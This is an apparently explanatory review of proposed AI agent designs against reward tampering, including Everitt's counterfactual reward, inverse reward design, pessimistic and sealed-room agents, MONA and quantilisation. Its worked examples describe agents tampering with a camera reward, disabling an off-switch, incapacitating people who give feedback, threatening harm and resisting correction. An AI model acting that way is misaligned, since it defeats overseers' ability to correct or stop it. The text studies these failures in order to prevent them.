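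Disconnecting the reward works only if the agent can't yet run the test, or hasn't thought of it, while rewards are still arriving. In the earlier example, one test added 19.28 to the agent's expected reward over 1,000 steps. Suppose the designers disconnect the reward after step ten. The agent can still test on the first step, and the result is just as useful, because the agent will spend the other 999 steps pursuing the reward it would have received. An agent that knows about the cut-off in advance should therefore test before it happens.

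### Rewards from a policy the agent isn't following

In a 2018 doctoral thesis, Tom Everitt described an agent that goes on receiving rewards but judges its plans only by the rewards that a known safe policy would have received. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, gave a formula for such an agent, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the algorithm. For each policy it considers, the agent goes through three steps:

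1. It predicts what would happen if it followed that policy, including the feedback it would get.
2. From this prediction and its past experience, it infers what its users want, and so what feedback they would have given if it had followed the safe policy from the start.
3. It derives a reward function from this hypothetical feedback and uses it to score the events it predicted in the first step.

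It then follows the policy with the highest score. If $h$ is the predicted history, $\tilde d$ is one possible set of feedback under the safe policy, and $\mathrm{RP}$ is a program that turns feedback into scores, the score is

$$\tilde R(h)=\sum_{\tilde d}P\big(\tilde d\mid h,\ \mathrm{do}(\pi^{\text{safe}})\big)\,\mathrm{RP}(h\mid\tilde d).$$

The "do" marks a hypothetical question: given everything in $h$, what feedback would the agent have received if it had followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ instead?

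Everitt and colleagues use a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user values each kind of item at either +1 or −1, and the agent doesn't know which. It can ask an expert, who tells the truth, or a fool, who says both are worth +1. Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and each is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. An agent that takes feedback at face value asks the fool, pushes both items into the goal area and counts a reward of 2, although on average they are worth nothing to the user.

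Now suppose the safe policy is to ask the expert. The fool gives the same answer whatever the user wants, so the agent can't learn from it what the expert would have said. If the agent asks the expert, it can learn which items are worth 1 and bring only those, which earns it 1 on average. Armstrong and colleagues' second agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say, works the same way.

In the box and camera example, the safe policy would presumably leave the camera alone. If the agent holds up the sheet of paper and receives a reward of 1.0, it learns something about the wiring. But under the safe policy the view would have stayed clear, and both readings would have predicted the same rewards. The test result therefore doesn't affect how the agent scores its plans, and, as Cohen points out, it never changes the relative weight the agent gives the two readings.

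Under this design, the agent also gains nothing by corrupting the feedback, because corrupted feedback isn't what the safe policy would have produced. The rule for scoring plans stays the same over time, so the agent has no reason to abandon a plan it made earlier. Cohen sees no serious obstacle except the amount of computation required, and considers this design the most likely of the three published algorithms to work as intended.

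Its main weakness is that the safe policy may never come across the information the agent needs. The agent can't ask for a particular piece of information and use the answer; it can learn it only if the safe policy would have led to it. Everitt and Hutter suggest choosing a policy that acts at random or seeks knowledge, so that the hypothetical feedback covers more situations. In the example of the box and the camera, that could defeat the purpose of the safe policy, because a knowledge-seeking policy would be likely to hold a sheet of paper up to the camera to see what happened, and a random one might block the camera by accident. Even a cautious policy would produce some of the same evidence if it ever encountered glare on the lens.

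### Preferences in the state of the world

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduces Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, an algorithm that infers what people want from the state in which a robot finds the world. The algorithm uses the fact that people arrange a house to suit themselves before the robot arrives. For example, if a vase in the middle of a busy room is unbroken, somebody has probably been taking care to walk around it.

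The robot assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting for $T$ steps, and that her actions led to the present state $s_0$. Her reward in a state is $\theta\cdot f(s)$, where $f$ lists features such as the number of broken vases and $\theta$ says how much she cares about each. The robot also assumes that she nearly always picks the best action when it is much better than the others, and acts almost at random when it isn't. It can then calculate how probable the present state would be for any $\theta$, by adding up every past $\tau$ that could have led there:

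$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta).$$

The algorithm starts with a guess at $\theta$, simulates the possible pasts and weights each one by its probability given the state the robot found. It then adjusts $\theta$ to make the pasts with higher weights more probable, and repeats these steps until $p(s_0\mid\theta)$ stops rising. Finally, the robot adds the inferred reward to the reward its designers specified, with a factor that sets the balance between them.

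Suppose there is a 50% chance that a careless Alice would have broken any given vase by now, and a 2% chance that a careful Alice would have. Each intact vase then multiplies the odds that she is careful by 0.98/0.5, or 1.96, and five intact vases multiply them by about 29. A vase in a corner she never visits would be intact either way, so the robot learns nothing from it.

Shah and colleagues found both the strength and the weakness in tests on five small simulated worlds. Their robot avoided a vase that nobody had told it to avoid. After seeing two apples in a basket, it went and picked more, with no instructions at all. In another world it found a toy train running and one of two batteries gone, and put the remaining battery into the train before it stopped. But when a vase stood on the robot's route and far from Alice's, the robot broke it. (This happened when the robot knew where Alice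 had started. If it had been unsure, it would have considered pasts in which she walked past the vase.)

Two simpler methods, which penalise changes to the world, spared that vase but did worse on other tasks. The agent picked no apples with either method. With one, it immediately broke a moving toy train to stop its position from changing.

The battery example also shows a kind of doubt that waiting can't resolve. The robot concluded both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences explain the missing battery almost equally well. It had only one snapshot to help it decide between them.

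This first version needed designers to supply the rules of the environment and the list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned models to simulate human actions backwards, and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. An agent in the real world also could not see the whole starting state at once. Cohen therefore imagines one that keeps investigating what the world was like when the agent was switched on. It might keep learning for years, but it could never learn more about its goal than it would have known from seeing that whole world on the first day.

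Such an agent can't test the two readings of its reward, because putting up a sheet of paper doesn't change the state it started in. But that starting state may still favour one reading. If people had only wanted the camera to see a high number, they could have taped a "1.0" in front of it themselves. They didn't, which is evidence for the distal reading, just as the unbroken vase is evidence that Alice cares about vases.

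How much the missing sheet proves depends on what the agent thinks those people could have done. If it believes they couldn't have pulled off the trick, the sheet's absence means little. Cohen has tried to work out what an agent should assume about which options were open to the people who shaped its world, but hasn't found a satisfying answer even in theory.

### The designed reward as a clue

A designer usually writes a reward function with certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should treat that function as evidence about what the designer wants, and should remember which situations it was written for.

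In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward that works well in her test world, which contains dirt, grass and targets. Later the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. If it takes her reward literally, it drives straight through the lava.

Let $\tilde w$ be the reward weights Alice wrote, $\tilde M$ the training world and $w$ one candidate for the weights she really had in mind. The robot assumes that she was likely to write a reward to the extent that it produces behaviour she values in the training world:

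$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average amount of dirt, grass and so on that a robot following $\tilde w$ would cross in training, and $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. The robot computes $\tilde\phi$ by planning in the training world. It then scores the planned behaviour under each candidate $w$, compares that score with the scores Alice could have achieved by writing other rewards, and applies Bayes' rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this is roughly the same as updating as if the robot had watched $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour.

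The training world contains no lava, so the entry for lava in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the robot's belief about lava does not change. Suppose it considers lava rewards of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, and a shortcut across the lava would otherwise add 2 to its reward. Crossing then adds 2 on average, so a robot that maximised average reward would take the shortcut. In the experiments, the robot instead drew several candidate rewards from its beliefs and chose the plan with the best worst case. Crossing might reduce its reward by 8, so it would go round. Cohen notes that this caution is separate from the method of inference.

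A second experiment more closely resembles the case of the box and the camera. Two sensors agree about the terrain everywhere in the training world, but in the new world there are cells that one sensor classifies as a target and the other as grass. The literal robot follows the sensor that the designer's reward happened to rely on. The robot using inverse reward design remains uncertain about which sensor matters, because its training could not have shown this, and heads for a target on which both sensors agree.

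If the camera had a clear view throughout training, the goals "the number on the box" and "the number in the image" lead to the same behaviour during training, so the designed reward supports both equally. Rewards received after training don't count as evidence, so the robot stays unsure which goal is the intended one.

Designers can reduce the uncertainty beforehand by covering more situations, since a reward written for driving in clear weather may not suit fog. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and each reward is treated as a separate observation about the intended goal. If one environment had a sheet of paper in front of the camera, designers could write a reward that ignored the paper and so settle in advance a question that the agent can't test later.

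According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method also requires the robot to know all the rewards that the designer could have chosen and how it would behave under each. Cohen explains that if every option gave 0.8 in state 10, the agent would learn nothing from a reward of 0.8 there. By the same logic, an agent that knew its designers had no way to connect its reward directly to the box would not conclude from their use of a camera that they cared about the camera. But listing everything people could have built is much harder than listing possible weights, and Cohen finds little guidance on this in the original paper.

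The designs differ in where the goal information comes from and in what stops the agent from getting more:

| Design | Source of goal information | What limits it | Why the agent can't test the two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen reward | Rewards before the cut-off | The designers disconnect the reward | No reward arrives to compare with the predictions |
| Counterfactual reward | Rewards a safe policy would have received | What the safe policy would have come across | The safe policy leaves the view clear |
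| Reward Learning by Simulating the Past | The state of the world when the agent starts | There is only one starting state | New actions can't change that state |
| Inverse reward design | The reward written for training | Which situations the training included | The view was clear in training, and later rewards don't count |

### Acting on two readings at once

An agent that can't find out which reading is right still has to do something. If it gives the proximal reading a probability $p$, the rational choice is to maximise the weighted average

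$$p\,V_{\text{prox}}(\pi)+(1-p)\,V_{\text{dist}}(\pi),$$

where the two values are the rewards that policy $\pi$ would earn under each reading.

Suppose $p=0.3$. The agent spends a share $x$ of its effort on guarding the signal, which means keeping a "1.0" in front of the camera and preventing anyone from taking it down. It spends the rest on raising the number on the box. If reward rises in proportion to effort, the average is

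$$0.3x+0.7(1-x)=0.7-0.4x,$$

which is highest when $x=0$. The agent works entirely on the box, although it is far from certain that the box is what counts.

More often, returns diminish: the first lock on a door does more good than the tenth. If reward grows with the square root of effort, the agent maximises $0.3\sqrt{x}+0.7\sqrt{1-x}$. At the best split, a little more effort is worth the same on either side, so

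$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{x}}=\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{1-x}},\qquad x=\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.7^2}=\frac{9}{58}\approx 15.5\%.$$

The number on the box then reaches about 0.92 instead of 1. The outcome depends heavily on where the agent's probabilities happened to be when it stopped learning:

| Probability of the proximal reading | Effort spent guarding the signal, proportional returns | Effort spent guarding the signal, square-root returns | Number on the box, square-root returns |
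|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 1.2% | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 15.5% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | Any share is equally good | 50% | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 84.5% | 0.39 |

Cohen is optimistic that very capable agents would come close to satisfying both goals at once where possible. Because reward lies between 0 and 1 under either interpretation, neither goal can overwhelm the other. In the thought experiment, the agent would put a "1" in front of the camera and devote vast resources to protecting it, but it would also devote vast resources to the box, and so to making the world good.

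The share of effort can therefore be a poor guide to the damage. Suppose the agent is so capable that spending a share $x$ of its effort on either goal achieves $1-e^{-20x}$ of the maximum for that goal. Even a fifth of its effort would then achieve 98%. With $p=0.3$, it would spend about 48% of its effort on guarding the camera, but it would still achieve more than 99.99% of the maximum for each goal.

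This works if the goals are compatible. An agent could fence off the camera and leave the rest of the planet to people. The choice would be harder if energy were scarce because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, guarding the camera can always use more energy.

### The cost of never finding out

Unlike an ordinary agent that runs the test, an agent that can't learn from it keeps whatever belief it had in the distal reading. It also has no motive to run the test, however clever it is and however far ahead it plans. Cohen and colleagues concluded that no observation can refute the proximal reading, so an agent that keeps collecting evidence can only move towards that reading or leave its beliefs unchanged. If they are right, there is some reason to stop the agent's learning early.

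But the designers can't choose the 0.3. It results from the agent's initial biases and the evidence it saw before its information ran out, and Cohen describes the final probability as unknown. If it were 0.7, an agent with proportional returns would ignore the box forever, and nobody could give it evidence to change its mind.

Other mistakes also become permanent. If a robot assigns a probability of 0.75 to its owner preferring tea when the rewards stop, it will keep that estimate. It will serve tea even if the owner later comes to prefer coffee, because its goal is fixed by its estimate at the cut-off of how the owner would have rewarded it. Averaging over candidate goals doesn't help if the true goal isn't among them.

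Cohen calls this loss of flexibility the main drawback. He expects continual learning to be extremely helpful to advanced agents, and essential in some settings, so he doubts that many developers would give it up without a good reason. These designs are therefore most attractive to people who accept his argument about the test.

### Why would such an agent accept correction?

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people stop it, since they may know better. This is a large part of the appeal of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the agent loses this reason once it has learned all it can from people, even if it is still unsure of its goal. This objection is known as fully updated deference.

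Suppose an agent thinks its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It expects to gain 2 by going ahead and 0 if someone switches it off. If a supervisor knows whether the plan is harmful and will stop it only if it is, letting the supervisor decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent should wait. But suppose the agent believes that the supervisor's decision has nothing to do with its goal, and that the supervisor will stop the plan 40% of the time regardless. Waiting is then worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 it expects from going ahead. The agent therefore does better to disable the switch, even though it thinks there is a 40% chance that its plan is harmful.

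The objection applies most directly to the agent that no longer sees its reward. The others have some reason to keep learning from people's protests for a while. An agent that simulates the past might learn from a protest what people wanted when they arranged the world, though it would ignore a person who had changed their mind since. Everitt's agent can use a protest as evidence of what people would have said under the safe policy, and its designers could pick a policy that leaves plenty of time for comments. Eventually, though, both agents may become so confident in their predictions of what people would say that they stop learning from protests.

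An agent can know what people want and still not do it. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that scores its plans using only the feedback it has received so far. It may have worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but if the program that turns feedback into scores doesn't yet penalize stealing, the agent steals anyway. If it also foresees that new feedback will change its goal, it has a motive to prevent that feedback, for example by incapacitating the people who provide it.

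Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed the objection in a short debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Cohen thinks the case for averaging favours Russell, although neither debater mentioned it. If a capable agent can do nearly as well as possible under every reading it considers plausible, people have less need to correct it. This reply works only if the true goal is one of those readings and the goals are compatible. It doesn't help with the plan in the example above, which is either good or harmful, because the agent has no middle option.

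Another response is to give people a way to correct the agent instead of relying on its uncertainty. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) proposes a special input terminal through which people can close loopholes in the agent's goal, give it a new goal or force it to switch itself off. Their input changes the goal directly, whether or not the agent finds it informative. But an agent that cares what its future goal will be could keep people away from the terminal or enter an easy goal itself, much as the child in the earlier example chose which parent to ask.

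One way to remove that motive is to have the agent plan as if its current goal will never change. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no reason to interfere with an update, because it doesn't plan for one. For the same reason, it has no reason to keep the terminal working or to avoid starting processes that people can't stop. In their example, an agent with the goal of making diamonds can predict that its user wants only a million of them. It starts an unstoppable diamond-making process anyway, because its current goal rewards every diamond.

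Cohen similarly worries that a clever agent would make plans that still work after someone unplugs it, perhaps by first creating a helper to carry them out. An agent that averages the two readings would still have some motive to do this, since a helper could keep guarding the sheet of paper in front of the camera after people switched the original agent off.

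## Safety algorithms that keep learning but discourage the test

An agent that has stopped learning about its goal can no longer correct its mistakes about it. Other designs keep supplying the reward but change how the agent plans or learns. Under some of them, the experiment with the sheet of paper is no longer worth running. Under others, the agent may find out that its reward depends on the camera, but it has little to gain from knowing this.

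### Acting only when both readings approve

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that judges every plan by its worst plausible result. The agent ranks its world-models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a fraction $\beta$. It then follows the policy

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi,$$

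where $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of world-models it took and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward that model $\nu$ predicts for policy $\pi$. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent is "95% pessimistic".

In the earlier example, the agent gave the proximal reading a probability of 0.1 and the distal reading 0.9. A 95% pessimist has to include both, because 0.9 alone falls short of 0.95. Over 1,000 steps, its options look like this:

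| Plan | Reward if the proximal reading is right | Reward if the distal reading is right | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work only | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Test, then do what pays | 1,000 | 799.2 | 819.28 | 799.2 |
| Tamper throughout | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An agent that maximises average reward across the two readings runs the test, but a pessimistic agent, which maximises the worst case, doesn't. A longer horizon makes no difference, because testing always uses a step that could have gone to honest work, so its worst case is always lower by that step's reward. The pessimistic agent judges each action by the lower of its two predicted rewards, so a low prediction under either reading is enough to rule the action out. Tampering, for example, has a high predicted reward under the proximal reading but none under the distal one, so the agent doesn't tamper.

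The veto works only while both readings are in the set the agent considers. If the agent gave the proximal reading a probability of 0.9 and was only 85% pessimistic, it would consider nothing else and would tamper at once. Two chance events, such as glare on the lens, could also reduce the distal reading's probability below 0.001, and a 95% pessimistic agent would then ignore it.

Even when both readings are present, the agent may not be discouraged from testing. If holding up the paper loses no reward on either reading, the worst case for testing is 800, the same as for honest work, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. This is less likely in Cohen and Hutter's version of the distal reading, where the reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, because tampering would presumably annoy them. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument and ask readers to demand more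 rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

Their theorem is more rigorous and covers any event that has never happened before, such as the agent taking over the camera. For each such event $E$, the agent's hypotheses include a copy of the true world with one change: if $E$ ever happens, the reward is zero from then on. Until $E$ happens, the copy predicts exactly what the true model predicts, so no evidence can count against it. If the copy is in the set, every plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent picks another plan, or asks a human mentor to choose if it has no other. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

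$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world-model, and $c_E$ is the weight of the altered copy relative to the original.

The bound can require extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is 0.1, keeping the risk below 1% takes a $\beta$ of 99.999%. Letting the mentor act for a while first would help, because the agent would learn about the world before making decisions. If that raised $w(\mu)$ to 50%, a $\beta$ of 99.95% would be enough. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but the theorem protects only against events that have never happened before. If a person has already put a sheet of paper in front of the camera, it would not be unprecedented for the agent to do the same, although a permanent takeover still would be.

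A pessimistic agent would explore very little on its own, so the mentor also helps it learn. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor decide. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a coin at every step, with heads earning 1 and tails 0.5, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

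This agent can compare channels, but mostly with evidence that someone else provides. If the mentor checks the camera's reading against the box, the agent learns from the result. The agent won't run a check that some plausible world-model predicts would cause a loss, so it may stay unsure forever about a question that an easy test could settle.

The algorithm as written would need far too much computation for all but the simplest sets of world-models, and nobody has a bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Milder versions might be practical, but Cohen and Hutter mention a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that he was trying to build a pessimistic agent that worked in practice and found it "tricky".

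### A sealed room

A short-sighted agent has less to gain from a test because it has less time to use the result. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines short-sightedness with a physical barrier. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards. It maximizes only the reward in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode.

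The agent receives all the reward it cares about before anything it has said or done can affect the outside world. Taking over a power station would earn it nothing, even if it saw exactly how to do so. The design therefore doesn't depend on how the agent interprets its reward. Even an agent that knows its reward comes from the operator's keyboard has nothing to gain by affecting the outside world.

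The agent also has little reason to experiment inside the room. At the start of each episode it picks its most probable world-model and plans as if that model were true, so its plans place no value on testing whether another model is better. A human mentor explores instead, taking over for whole episodes. The agent is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain that handovers become rare because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has only a finite amount of information to gain. They prove that the agent still learns to collect at least as much reward as the mentor.

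The weak point is that the agent could wrongly believe that outside events affect its current reward. It would then have a motive to influence them, and the belief might fit everything it had seen. The designers therefore make the agent favour world-models that need little memory. They assume that a model which wrongly ties the reward to the outside world, yet still predicts accurately, needs more memory than a correct model because it has to represent more of the world. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty on memory increases.

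The evidence for the assumption is indirect. On a public leaderboard of game-playing agents, the programs that scored above the median used more memory in larger environments. That fits the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it falls well short of establishing the specific claim about dangerous world-models.

Because the guarantee holds only "eventually", it does not cover an early period. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn quickly that opening the door ends the reward, because the mentor can demonstrate it many times. The agent never sees the outside world directly, so it would probably learn about the door long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans outside.

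Within the room, the agent still pursues high reward by any means. If the operator asks for a solution, the agent tries to produce a convincing one, which may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because the operator can try again. After finding a fault in one solution, the operator could ask in the next episode for the best argument against a new proposal, and so become a better judge. The agent might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets full reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

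The design makes the agent much less useful, because an agent that has to finish everything in a single session can answer questions but can't run a factory. Like the pessimistic agent, it would also need an impossible amount of computation.

### From decoupled approval to MONA

In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval for agents that learn habits without a world-model. In this method, a person rates a different action from the one the agent takes. The agent can still tamper with its ratings, but a corrupted rating applies to the other action, so it doesn't turn the tampering into a habit.

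In the earlier example, tampering added 5 to ratings of 0.7 and 0.2. Suppose the 0.7 is for work and the 0.2 is for tampering, and the agent does each half the time. With ordinary feedback, work gets 0.7 and tampering gets 5.2, so the agent soon only tampers. With decoupled feedback, half the ratings of each action get the extra 5, so ratings of work average 0.7 + 2.5 = 3.2 and ratings of tampering average 0.2 + 2.5 = 2.7. Work still averages 0.5 more than tampering, so the agent does more of it.

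A more capable agent could presumably raise only the ratings given to tampering, in which case the errors would no longer cancel. The agent also never compares one channel with another, because everything it learns comes from the same rating form.

Approval of single actions returned in *MONA* (2025), whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It deals with reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action earns little but sets up a trick that pays off later. Ordinary training encourages the early action because it passes credit back from later rewards. MONA trains the agent to choose the action with the best immediate reward,

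$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a r(s,a),$$

so later rewards never strengthen the preparation.

Short-sightedness alone would also discourage useful preparation. MONA makes up for this by putting an overseer's foresight into the immediate reward. AXRP (2025), a podcast that interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about the method, described the standard as "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good". An invented example with 11 steps shows how the pieces fit together:

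| First action | Camera reward now | Camera reward over 11 steps | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 0.8 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Fetch a better tool | 0 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| Fetch a sheet of paper marked "1.0" | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours the paper. An agent that considered only the camera's next number would keep working and never fetch the tool, but one trained with MONA fetches it because the overseer can see what the tool is for.

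The overseer has to give her rating before she sees the outcome. If she watched the camera's number rise to 1.0 and then approved of whatever had led to it, the later reward would be back in the training signal, and training would again reinforce the trick.

An experiment is another action whose benefit comes later, so this agent has no incentive of its own to test what its reward means. It would run a test only if the overseer approved, so people can let it compare channels when they think that is safe. The drawback is that the agent depends on the overseer's judgement, and she won't encourage a good plan if its early steps look pointless to her.

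MONA also does not prevent a trick that fits into a single step. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to, so writing a long report or a large piece of code might be a single step. *MONA* acknowledges that such steps are very hard to evaluate, and an overseer who misses the trick will approve it.

Short-sightedness also doesn't help with an agent that already favours the proximal reading. In the example from the start of this section, an agent that cared only about its next camera reward and gave the proximal reading a probability of 0.9 would expect a reward of 0.9 from tampering and 0.8 from work, so it would tamper immediately, without needing a test.

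### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed, limits the damage from faulty signals by making the agent search less hard for the highest reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues give a bound on how much this helps in their paper on corrupted reward channels.

Their agent first visits every state and notes the observed rewards. It then picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. A high threshold means better states but fewer of them, which raises the chance that the chosen one is corrupt. With $|S|$ states, of which at most $q$ are corrupt, the best compromise is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, and the average regret per step is then at most

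$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

If 1 of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.968. The bound assumes that good states are plentiful, so at least 3.2% of states, or about 32, have true rewards that high. The agent therefore has at most about a 3.2% chance of choosing the corrupt state. Even if that state is worthless, the agent can expect at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94 per step, so its regret is at most about 0.06.

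With 2 corrupt states in 1,000 the bound is about 0.09. Under the same conditions, the two Bayesian agents in the earlier theorem could end up with a regret of 0.999. But the protection weakens quickly as corruption spreads:

| Share of states that are corrupt | Largest average regret |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.75 |

The agent visits every state, including those where something blocks the camera, so it doesn't avoid the test. It never learns which state is corrupt, but it doesn't need to, because it stays safe by making little use of what it finds in those states.

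That depends on corrupt states being rare among the attractive ones, which might not be true for an agent that can print its own signs. There may be only a few ways to raise the number on the box to 1.0, but there are thousands of ways to show the camera a "1.0", so an agent choosing randomly among all of these would usually be tampering.

Developers of language models use a related method. They start with a model that predicts human text, then train it for reward with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the new behaviour becomes less probable under the original model. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* shows that this can fail even if the people being imitated are entirely trustworthy, because the penalty keeps the agent close to a prediction of their behaviour rather than to what they would actually do.

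A careful predictor gives almost every action some probability. If it assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a person starting to tamper, an agent that is certain to start receives a penalty of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, for that choice. If the predictor then assigns a high probability to continued tampering, the agent receives almost no further penalty while it keeps collecting the extra reward. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* proves that the penalty is unreliable for advanced agents when the original model is a Bayesian predictor. Its experiment with a language model suggests that the theory is relevant in practice, although current systems were too weak to show exactly the predicted failure.

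The pessimistic agent responds to the same uncertainty in the opposite way, treating doubt about whether its mentor would ever take an action as a reason to avoid that action. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take, provided that its world-models are rich enough to recognise such actions.

### Rewards as evidence, with a limit on actions

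The remaining designs change what the agent maximises. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, start with an agent that uses its reward to learn an unknown utility function $u$, which measures how good each state of the world is. They prove that, without further changes, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, because it can alter its evidence about $u$ to point to a goal that is easy to satisfy.

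In one chess example, the agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the goal of avoiding a loss and 1/3 to the goal of losing. It can keep the game level, which is worth 0 under both goals, or lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. If it rigs the sensor, it treats the reported reward as proof that losing was the goal all along and counts the loss as a full success.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's actions. The agent has two sets of beliefs about reward. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that it will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the state is really worth $r$, given what it believes about its goal. It may take an action only if the two agree in every state that the action could lead to:

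$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every } r.$$

Rigging the sensor fails this requirement because the agent would be certain to observe a reward of 1 but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that defeat is worth 1. Losing without rigging the sensor is allowed, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent keeps the game tied.

The tea robot had the same protection as long as it used the same figures to predict its owner's button presses and to interpret them. Here the designers make that condition a rule about which actions the agent may take. The agent can still learn from what it observes. As Everitt and Hutter put it, you shouldn't learn whether there is milk by deciding to look in the fridge, but you should by seeing milk there. Rigging the sensor is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

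The rule was tested in a small simulation with 20 states, 10 possible utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. An ordinary agent always chose a state where its sensor reported 3 regardless of the truth. Under most settings, the rule excluded every state with a distorted sensor from the restricted agent's choices.

Whether the rule forbids the test with the sheet of paper depends on the agent's list of possible goals. Suppose the box shows 0.4, the paper shows 1.0, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the reward will follow the camera. If every goal on the list concerns the box, the state is worth 0.4 under all of them, so the agent's two sets of beliefs disagree and the rule forbids the test. If the list also includes "the goal is a high number in the camera's image", with a probability of 10%, the two sets agree and the test is allowed. Everitt and Hutter recognise that some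 utility functions directly favour self-deception. The designers have to leave those off the list, which means deciding in advance that the proximal reading is wrong.

Designers also have to supply beliefs about the goal that match the agent's predictions whenever its sensors are working. In the simulation, two states where the sensors were known to work were enough to derive these beliefs, but Everitt and Hutter leave open how to derive them in general. Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that sensors go wrong only when the agent interferes with them, so a camera with an unexpected fault would mislead the agent.

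### Scoring the future with today's reward program

Current-reward-function optimisation protects the program that computes the reward. The agent predicts the states a plan would lead to and scores them with its current program. Rewriting the program to give maximum reward would earn nothing, because the current version scores the plan. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves.

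They illustrate it with their grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the first reward program mistakenly favours rocks. The user will correct it if the agent comes past, and the agent can also reach the settings and change them itself. What it does depends on how it plans:

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets rocks and diamonds both to +1 and collects both |
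| Uses the current program, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the current program, and ignores the effect of corrections | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and collects diamonds once corrected |

The last agent plans as if its current goal will never change, so it has no reason to resist the correction. Everitt and colleagues prove this under two conditions. The program must score only the state of the world, not its own settings, and it must affect the world only through the agent's actions. The second condition would fail if others could read the program, because the agent might then rewrite it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate.

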